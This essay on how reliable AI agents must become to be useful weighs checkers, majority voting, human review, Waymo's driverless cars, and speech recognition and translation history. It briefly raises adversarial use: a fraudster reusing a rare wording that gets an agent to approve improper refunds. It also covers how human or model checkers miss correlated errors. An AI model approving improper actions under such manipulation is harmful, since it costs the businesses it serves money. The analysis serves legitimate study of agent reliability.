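Instead of retraining the agent that ships from the wrong warehouse or giving it better notes, the wholesaler can program its order system to look up each customer's warehouse and reject a shipping label from any other. The agent may go on making the mistake for years, but no parcel will ship from the wrong warehouse. People who expect work to change in this way think companies can automate a great deal before agents stop making rare errors, as long as they arrange tasks so that something catches those errors or they do no harm. Companies apply the same idea when they limit driverless taxis to certain areas and put factory robots behind fences.

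### Making errors harmless

A company can start by giving the agent fewer kinds of work. If an agent succeeds on 99% of ordinary requests, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 54% of the rest, its overall success rate is 90%. If the company sends the difficult fifth to its staff instead, the agent's success rate rises to 99% with no change to the model. This works only if the company can recognise a difficult request before the agent starts on it, so it does little about random failures.

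Ordinary software can also limit what the agent does. *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production*, by Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, describes an agent that changes the address on customer account 132 instead of 123 because of a typo in a support ticket. The customer database accepts the change because the agent has permission to edit any account. Jones would have the model only propose the change. A separate program would compare the proposal with what the customer approved and, if they match, issue a single-use permission covering one address on one account. The comparison needs a trustworthy record, though, because the program will let the mistake through if the approved request contains the same typo.

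Some work doesn't need a model. Salesforce's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes an agent that became much more reliable when its developers moved arithmetic, scheduling and similar calculations into ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time. The model still handled the ambiguous parts, such as working out how a code repository was organised.

The remaining errors do less damage when actions can be reversed. An agent can save an email as a draft, or edit a copy of a program, which replaces the original only if it passes automatic tests. Software can attach a unique identifier to each payment so that the bank's server detects a retry and doesn't pay twice. Agents that click through web pages can pick the wrong box, but they have fewer ways to go wrong with a tool that accepts only an account number and an address.

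A company can require a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo. Approving every step soon becomes impractical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex ones. Of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, often without access to the customer's whole system, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo.

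The agent also needs a way to hand work to a person. Jones suggests that software do this automatically when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, and cancel the agent's pending reply once a person has answered. The threshold will not catch errors the agent makes with high confidence.

### Voting and checking

When no simple rule can separate good answers from bad ones, a company can run the agent several times and take the majority answer. If three independent runs each succeed 90% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority answer is therefore right 97.2% of the time, and the failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

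If an agent fails on 10% of runs, a checker that catches nine in ten of those failures leaves only 1% of runs with undetected errors, so the customer gets 99% reliability instead of 90%. A person still has to redo the 9% that the checker catches, along with any good work it rejects by mistake. If it rejects 5% of the good runs, 13.5% of all runs go to a person.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If half of the agent's failures come from requests that every run gets wrong, perhaps because they depend on a rule the agent doesn't know, the vote succeeds only about 94.2% of the time. A checker that shares the agent's misunderstandings also misses more failures. If it catches 90% of one half of the failures but only 50% of the other half, 3% of runs fail undetected instead of 1%.

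Real models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could never take the panel past 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so checking whether a refund went to the right account may be easier.

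Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so voting among models may become less useful as they improve. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

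*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models are wrong on the same share *β* of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. All 67 models in Chen's test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (about 5%), though errors in the answer key may explain some of these failures. Voting can also fall far short of this limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

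The strongest case for voting is still *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is one rival wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

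1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With one error per 1,000 answers, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The researchers also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which made it rarer for two votes on the same move to be wrong. But they gave every agent a correct strategy and the exact position of the disks, and few offices can describe their work in that much detail. Most companies would gain more from a checker that works differently from the agent, such as a test that runs the code or a comparison with the bank's records, than from more voting.

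### How companies use agents now

Companies were already working around agents' errors in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and 15 had no benchmark.

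One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Other teams gave their agents only the permissions of the employee using them, or released them to their own staff first, because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was nearby. Respondents most often named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main development priority. They had put agents to work without solving that problem, which is good evidence that agents can be useful before their last errors disappear.

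The study is weaker evidence of how common these practices are. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events and their own contacts. They also looked for systems that had reached real users, so companies that gave up hardly appear. The interviews also predate the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

Several companies have continued the pattern in 2026. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents at the American utility Duke Energy run engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that Duke and the grid operator PJM are having success with AI in parts of the process for connecting new projects. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents help to prepare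 credit assessments, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. The bank extended the system to about 1,500 staff after a pilot with 150, and it handles more than 70 tasks, according to *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools To 1,500 Bankers* (Faridi, 2026). Bank of Singapore expects its agents, which gather information for relationship managers, to cut the time to open a wealthy client's account from more than 30 business days to 15, according to AsiaOne's *OCBC seeks to speed up wealth client onboarding with agentic AI* (2026).

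Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. The figures also mostly measure speed or scale, not how often the agents make mistakes or how many of those mistakes staff catch.

Rearranging work can itself take years. Lorica reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent for its fans. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI prototypes had never reached wide use. Tight restrictions can also stop an agent from handling a case its developers didn't foresee. The ride-hailing company Lyft therefore doesn't prescribe every step its agent takes, though it sends sensitive matters such as fraud to people.

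### The people left to catch the errors

Most of these arrangements rely on a person to catch whatever the software misses. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is difficult, drawing mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. An operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal, but operators who only watch get no practice and their skills fade. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Similarly, a banker who has written hundreds of credit assessments may notice a strange one, but it is less clear how a banker who has only approved them would learn to do so.

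Rare failures are also hard to notice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. Reading a credit assessment is a more active task, so the time limit may not carry over, but a reviewer who has seen 500 good assessments in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its reviewer catches 90% of the failures, so that failures go undetected on 1% of tasks. If the agent's failure rate drops to 1% but the reviewer, now less alert, catches only half the failures, 0.5% of tasks still have undetected failures, so a tenfold improvement in the agent has only halved the failures the company misses.

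Careful checking can also use up the time that automation saves. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Suppose a person takes an hour to write an assessment. If checking an agent's draft takes 20 minutes and one draft in ten needs a complete rewrite, the average falls to 26 minutes. If a proper check takes 50 minutes, the average is 56, and even a perfect agent would save only ten minutes per assessment if somebody checked every draft. To save more time, the company has to check less, and then it needs the high reliability that checking was supposed to make unnecessary.

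Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly do the work by hand or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also warned against creating extra failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The last irony she described was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

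Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, are somewhat more encouraging. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for problems. But many of them presumably learned to program without agents, and the data don't show how many errors they missed.

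Supervision is harder still when a person joins only after the agent has failed. The software developer Boris Tane has argued that agents should respond first when a company's systems break, and should call an engineer only if they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many such problems, but worries about complex incidents in which they try one repair after another and make things worse. The engineers who join will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents changed, possibly while the agents are still changing things.

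Hochstein is making a prediction and gives no figures for how often this would happen. Companies could reduce the danger by limiting the agent's attempts, recording every change and keeping a switch that stops the agent immediately. But an agent that repairs live systems needs permission to change them, so its owner can't make all of its mistakes harmless. Incidents could become rarer while the worst ones last longer, and an average failure rate would not show that the worst ones were lasting longer.

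### Growth in use is weak evidence of reliability

Companies that successfully rearrange work can use agents far more without the agents becoming any more reliable. A company might begin with 1,000 requests a day, add a checker that reduces undetected failures from 10% of requests to 1%, and expand to 100,000 requests a day. Someone looking at its sales figures and customer surveys would think the agent had become much better, although it would still fail on 10% of requests.

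Changes in how people use agents can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed. It also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so use could keep rising for some time even if model progress stopped.

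To find out whether its agent has improved, a company has to record how often the agent fails on a fixed mix of tasks before anyone corrects its work. It also needs to measure the staff time each finished task takes and the failures that get past its checks, which it can estimate by having experts examine a random sample of approved work. A second checker might cut undetected failures from 1% to 0.1% without changing how often the agent fails.

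## Do driverless cars show what to expect of agents?

Karpathy's forecast that agents will take a decade draws heavily on his five years of work on Tesla's cars. Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a machine that impressed people in demonstrations long before it could do the job. Waymo eventually put them into service while they still made rare errors. But some of what delayed them, such as the price of a car, doesn't apply to software.

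### From demonstrations to a taxi service

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. No entrant finished the first. Stanford University's car, Stanley, used machine learning to help win the second, and in 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, as Freakonomics Radio recounts. The races persuaded one forecaster that driverless cars were close, but desert tracks have no pedestrians or police officers waving traffic through red lights. The forecaster admitted in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) that "only the easiest part of the problem was solved".

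Better-informed people were wrong too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped his son wouldn't need a driving licence. In early 2016 another forecaster made about a dozen even-odds bets that self-driving ride sharing would reach ten US cities by July 2023. According to *Self driving car bets*, the first service that might have counted opened in Phoenix in 2022. By contrast, the investor Kai-Fu Lee correctly doubted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

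In 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent bet on when driverless cars would arrive. Avent thought they would be ready by his infant daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, so she would never have to learn to drive. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

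By then driverless taxis were running in several cities. Waymo had begun running cars with nobody in the driver's seat around Phoenix in late 2017, and opened the driverless service there to the public in October 2020. Most of its rivals gave up. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, once valued at $30 billion, had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023, when one dragged a pedestrian. General Motors ended the service in December 2024. The podcast Inside AI with Aarjay links the shutdown to the accident, though General Motors had also lost billions on the project.

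Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that growth to a million weekly rides by early 2026. Waymo was giving just over half a million a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

### Safe on average, barred from the freeway

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

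An independent study by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Lewinsky notes in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was the exception.

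Waymo's crash rate has also been falling. Its safety page includes an older count of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The average over all 271.3 million miles is 0.29, which implies about 0.22 for the 200 million miles in between. If the rate falls as a power of the distance driven, these figures give an exponent of about 0.37, and cutting the rate tenfold (another nine) would take nearly 500 times as many miles. But two data points can't establish the shape of a curve, and Waymo's mix of cities changed between them. Other drivers also cause many of the crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one that began with a pickup truck falling off a bridge. Better software can avoid only some of these crashes, so the rate probably can't fall below a certain level, however well Waymo's cars drive.

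In November 2026 California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways. The trouble had begun in the spring, when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and from 16 June it updated the software to detect and avoid these zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

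Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but three days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*; Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

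Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One recall concerned police officers' hand signals at junctions, which an update had already addressed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

These incidents are consistent with the safety figures. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, so the incidents would not have added to a count of injuries. They were also rare. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave nearly three million rides between 1 October and 9 November, so 11 incidents come to about one in 260,000 rides, or more than five nines of reliability. The cars must have failed at a far higher rate per closed lane they encountered, which is the rate that matters to somebody working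 in the lane.

A large fleet also meets rare situations often. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 780,000 miles. Waymo's cars had driven about 350 times that distance by June 2026, so a situation that an ordinary driver meets once in a lifetime would have come up about 350 times. Human drivers would respond to it in different ways, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so three of them may follow one another into a construction site.

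### Why safety took so long to prove

Even a perfect car would have needed years on the road to prove that it was safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel. If fatalities occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is approximately *e*^(−*λn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *λ*, a tester has to drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5%, which gives

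*n* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

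Showing that the cars are better than people takes even longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The same hundred cars would need more than two centuries to drive that far. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

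That calculation uses only miles driven as evidence. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop such a vehicle without many precautions, so the useful calculation is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have. Developers can also measure events that are more common than deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car is no worse. Waymo can therefore be confident about injuries even though its total distance only recently approached 275 million miles.

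The miles also come from many different versions of the car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the past record. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months has the same problem.

### What else delayed the cars

Much of the early work on driverless cars went into perception. A car has to work out from cameras and other sensors what is around it and how those objects are moving, whereas a software agent usually receives text, a database record or a screenshot, which today's models can already read well. Agent developers therefore avoid most of this part of the delay. But a car must also understand what the objects it detects mean. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, complained to the industry about cars that failed to respond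 to flares, smoke and traffic cones (Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes the letter). A car may detect every cone in a row and still not understand that the row closes the lane. Agents make similar mistakes when they read an instruction correctly but miss what it implies.

In 2010, Lee expected liability and regulation to cause much of the delay. National Review quotes his argument that juries would award far more against a carmaker than against an ordinary driver, so the cars would have to be much safer than people before companies took the risk. He also expected "the timidity of government regulators" to delay approval beyond 2026. The record only partly supports this. California approved Waymo's paid driverless service, including freeways, in March 2024, but Waymo didn't offer passengers freeway trips there until November 2025. The state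 barred the cars from freeways only after repeated incidents, and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's order didn't apply. Lee won the bet, but unfinished technology seems to have mattered at least as much as timid regulators. The bet was about whether people without licences could widely use driverless cars, so it is better evidence of how slowly the technology spread than of how slowly its errors disappeared.

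Agents largely avoid the hardware costs of driverless cars. In 2018 Waymo announced deals with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 vehicles, but eight years later its fleet was about a twentieth of that size, so the supply of cars didn't hold it back. Karpathy thinks the fleet stayed small because the service lost money on its cars and their operation. Caution about rare failures could also have kept it small, and we can't tell from the fleet's size which mattered more.

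Remote staff add to these costs. Reimer told Sataua that the service "is not autonomous driving" because people still work behind the scenes. The cost per ride falls only if the cars need help less often, so rare failures can keep a service expensive after it becomes safe.

### How the service began before the cars could drive everywhere

Waymo's cars drive only in chosen areas, on streets the company has mapped in detail. Each restriction removes part of the long tail of rare situations. None of the cities in Waymo's safety comparison gets much snow, so the cars there can have an excellent record without being able to drive through a blizzard. Before the November pause, Waymo's cars used freeways in only five of 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A company that gives an agent only routine requests limits the situations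 it faces in much the same way.

Waymo's cars apparently adapted better to new cities than to a new kind of road. Their injury crash rates in two newer markets, Austin (0.52 per million miles) and Atlanta (0.81), were similar to those in Phoenix (0.56) and Los Angeles (0.86). This supports Patel's suggestion that taking an agent into a new line of work could be like taking a finished car to a new city. Waymo had much more trouble on freeways, and withdrew from them twice within a year of opening them to passengers in California. An agent may similarly do well for a new customer but badly on a new kind of task.

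Remote helpers deal with some of the situations that remain. A car that can't tell which lane to take can stop and contact a member of staff, who chooses a lane or draws a path. The car still drives itself. The passenger waits briefly in a situation that would otherwise have ended the journey, and the company learns which situations its software can't yet handle.

This works only if the car recognises that it is in trouble. Waymo's June recall notice describes cars that could enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed", which suggests that they didn't recognise the danger. Stopping can also do harm, because a stationary car can block the road. The same NHTSA letter described vehicles that had obstructed ambulances and firefighters. An agent can usually pause more safely to ask its owner a question, although leaving a payment or database change half-finished can also do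 harm.

Waymo may need such limits for a long time. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000 for charity on whether, by January 2030, passengers in major cities will be able to use cars that drive themselves in all ordinary conditions. Carmack bet that they will and Atwood that they won't, as Atwood explains in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Carrying half a million people a week would not be enough to settle the bet, because the cars must also handle all ordinary conditions.

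### How far the comparison carries over

Agents should be much easier to improve than cars. A programmer can reject an agent's bad work and run the agent again, but nobody can undo a collision. Testing is also much faster. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, 30,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts. A company running 1,000 copies at once could finish them in a day if each run took less than 48 minutes. This would remove most of the long wait for proof of reliability, provided the runs resemble real work and the verifier is accurate.

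Copying improvements to every agent is less of an advantage over driverless cars than it might seem, because carmakers can do the same. Waymo sends software updates to its whole fleet, and it finished the update for police hand signals about two weeks before it filed the recall. But an agent's developer can collect experience much faster, because it doesn't have to buy a vehicle for each copy.

Driverless cars have an advantage over agents in that their failures are easy to see. Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor contact with another vehicle, and police notice when a taxi drives into a coned-off area. An agent's mistake, such as entering the wrong tax code, may go unnoticed until an auditor finds it. A developer may therefore learn less about rare failures from a million agent runs than Waymo learns from a million taxi rides.

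Karpathy replies that expensive software failures resemble car crashes. That is a good reason to require an agent with access to medical records to be as reliable as a driverless taxi, but it doesn't show that agents will take as long to become that reliable.

The best evidence that the last errors will persist comes from repairs that failed. Waymo knew what its cars had done wrong in the construction zones and had strong reason to fix it, but cars entered closed lanes again after both the June and November updates. The same may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the known violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic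 Control* (2026). NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed.

Fixing a few examples of a rare failure, then, doesn't necessarily prevent others of the same type. These cases are a biased sample, because successful repairs don't make the news, and the falling crash rate suggests that many repairs did work. A large language model might also learn more from a dozen examples of closed lanes than Waymo's software did, but optimists about agents would need to show that its failures stay fixed in new conditions.

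The number of years driverless cars took is much harder to apply to agents. Google's project took about 11 years to open a driverless service to the general public, and nobody knows how many of those years went into perception, road testing, hardware or handling rare events. If rare events took two of those years, agents could become dependable fairly soon, but if they took eight, Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks more reasonable.

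Agents also have a harder job in some respects. Driving is a single activity, and even a difficult junction allows only a few sensible actions. An agent may have to both reconcile invoices and repair servers, under rules that differ between employers. A developer could make an agent 99.99% reliable at reconciling invoices and still have most of the work left to do on repairing servers.

Some of the people that agents deal with will also try to make them fail. Pranksters can stop a robotaxi with a traffic cone, but most obstacles on the road aren't put there to deceive it. A fraudster who finds a one-in-a-million wording that gets an agent to approve an improper refund can use it a thousand times that afternoon. A failure that almost never occurred with ordinary requests then becomes common, and the developer has to fix it before the fraudster finds another.

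## What speech recognition, translation, text recognition and factory robots show

Karpathy's forecast relies on the history of driverless cars alone, and the history of another technology might have led him to a different forecast. Speech recognition, machine translation, postal address readers and factory robots also worked well in easy conditions long before they worked in hard ones. For each, we can ask when a good demonstration existed, how fast errors then fell, when people began to use it without checking the results, and what happened to the remaining errors.

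### Speech recognition on a standard test

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript.

By the summer of 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, machines could transcribe people reading aloud with an error rate below 5%. The same technology had an error rate above 45% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. In the main Switchboard test, strangers discuss a topic they have been given. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces the lowest Switchboard error rates from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and IBM's 8.0% in 2015. Progress stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s and resumed when researchers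 replaced their older statistical models with deep neural networks.

In 2016, Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had matched human transcribers. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) added the test recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly batch without telling the transcribers. The professionals had an error rate of 5.9% and the system 5.8%. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

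IBM suspected that the professionals could do better. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers who knew about the experiment, and a fourth to check their work. The best of them had a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Microsoft's next system, which Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reached 5.1% on Switchboard that August.

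IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, checked this for Microsoft. The machine's error rate was higher on the four new speakers (7.5%) than on the others (5.9%). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers' voices, also did worse on those four by almost the same margin, so those speakers were probably just harder to understand.

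The argument about parity was about how carefully the human transcribers had worked. Stolcke and Droppo call human accuracy a moving target, and cite a study in which even very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. A test whose answers come from such transcribers can't show that a machine's error rate is much lower than that.

The error rate fell from 43% to 5.1% in 22 years, a factor of 8.4. At that average pace, a tenfold cut, or one nine, takes about 24 years, far longer than the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's Tesla figures imply. The comparison is rough because the 1995 result came from different recordings and the later results were approaching the limit of the test.

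The pace was also uneven. In 2015 IBM's researchers extrapolated from the historical trend and expected machines to reach human accuracy within a decade, probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Two years later Microsoft matched IBM's best human transcriber with about the same 2,000 hours of recorded speech, by using better networks and combining the outputs of many of them.

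### The same technology on harder audio

Commercial speech recognition systems still made many errors after 2017, when the Switchboard results alone could have suggested that speech recognition was nearly finished. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from differences in pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

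Newer speech recognition models make far fewer mistakes for both Black and white speakers, but the relative gap between the two groups can widen as the models improve. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models and found that all of them had their highest error rate for Black speakers. That rate was 41.6% in an older model and only 8.45% in a recent one, Qwen3-1.7B. But Qwen3-1.7B's error rate for white speakers was 2.79%, a threefold difference and the largest relative gap of the nine. The remaining errors are therefore shrinking in number, but not necessarily becoming more evenly distributed across speakers.

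Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live speech recognition systems in October and November 2026. When 107 people read a well-known passage in a studio, error rates ran from 0.8% to 2.5%. When the same people whispered it, the error rate of Google's Gemini rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%, while that of Zoom's system rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. With a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, error rates ran from 38.7% to 94.9%. Mansoor and colleagues give no human error rate for those recordings, and some of the words may be impossible for anyone to make out.

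*FFASR* (2026), by Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, reports the same pattern in fifteen leading open models. Their error rates averaged 4.4% on clean speech, 10.1% in simulated rooms with little noise and 41.3% in rooms with a lot. The models ranged only from 3.8% to 5.4% on clean speech, but from 28.4% to 57.0% in heavy noise. A buyer who compared them in a quiet office would learn little about which one would work best in a noisy restaurant.

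Some of these failures are easy to fix once someone finds the cause. In Mansoor and colleagues' own installation, the Qwen3-ASR model left out 32.2% of the words in a set of whispered messages. The main cause was a separate program that decided which sounds were speech before the model received them. Making that program more lenient cut the missing words to 5.7% without any retraining. AI agents also depend on a good deal of software around the model, so some of their remaining errors may be just as easy to fix.

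People started using speech recognition before it could handle the hard cases. By 2020, Koenecke and colleagues note, millions were using it in virtual assistants, video subtitles and dictation. In a slide from around 2000, ISIP, a speech research group, described an error rate below 10% as acceptable and warned that errors are typically two to four times as common in the field as in evaluations. Ten wrong words in a hundred would be intolerable in most office work, but people who dictate know what the text should say, so they can easily find and fix errors on the spot.

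### Translation judged by the sentence and by the page

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no significant difference between the ratings of the two sets of translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

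Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations. When the professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the human version 86 times and the machine's 103 times, a difference that could easily be chance. When they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human version 104 times and the machine's 74 times, a statistically significant difference. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human version for both sentences and articles.

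One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". At least two of those would be acceptable in an isolated sentence, but a reader of the whole article might think it was about several apps. An agent can fail in a similar way by taking steps that each look sensible but don't fit together.

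The rebuttal relied on only four professionals to judge accuracy, and they often disagreed. It shows only that the sentence-level test missed a difference, not that the machine was much worse.

The system translated names inconsistently because it processed each sentence separately. More training on single sentences would not have helped. Today's language models can process a whole article at once, so they should make this mistake much less often. A change of design could therefore remove a class of errors that years of gradual improvement might have left in place.

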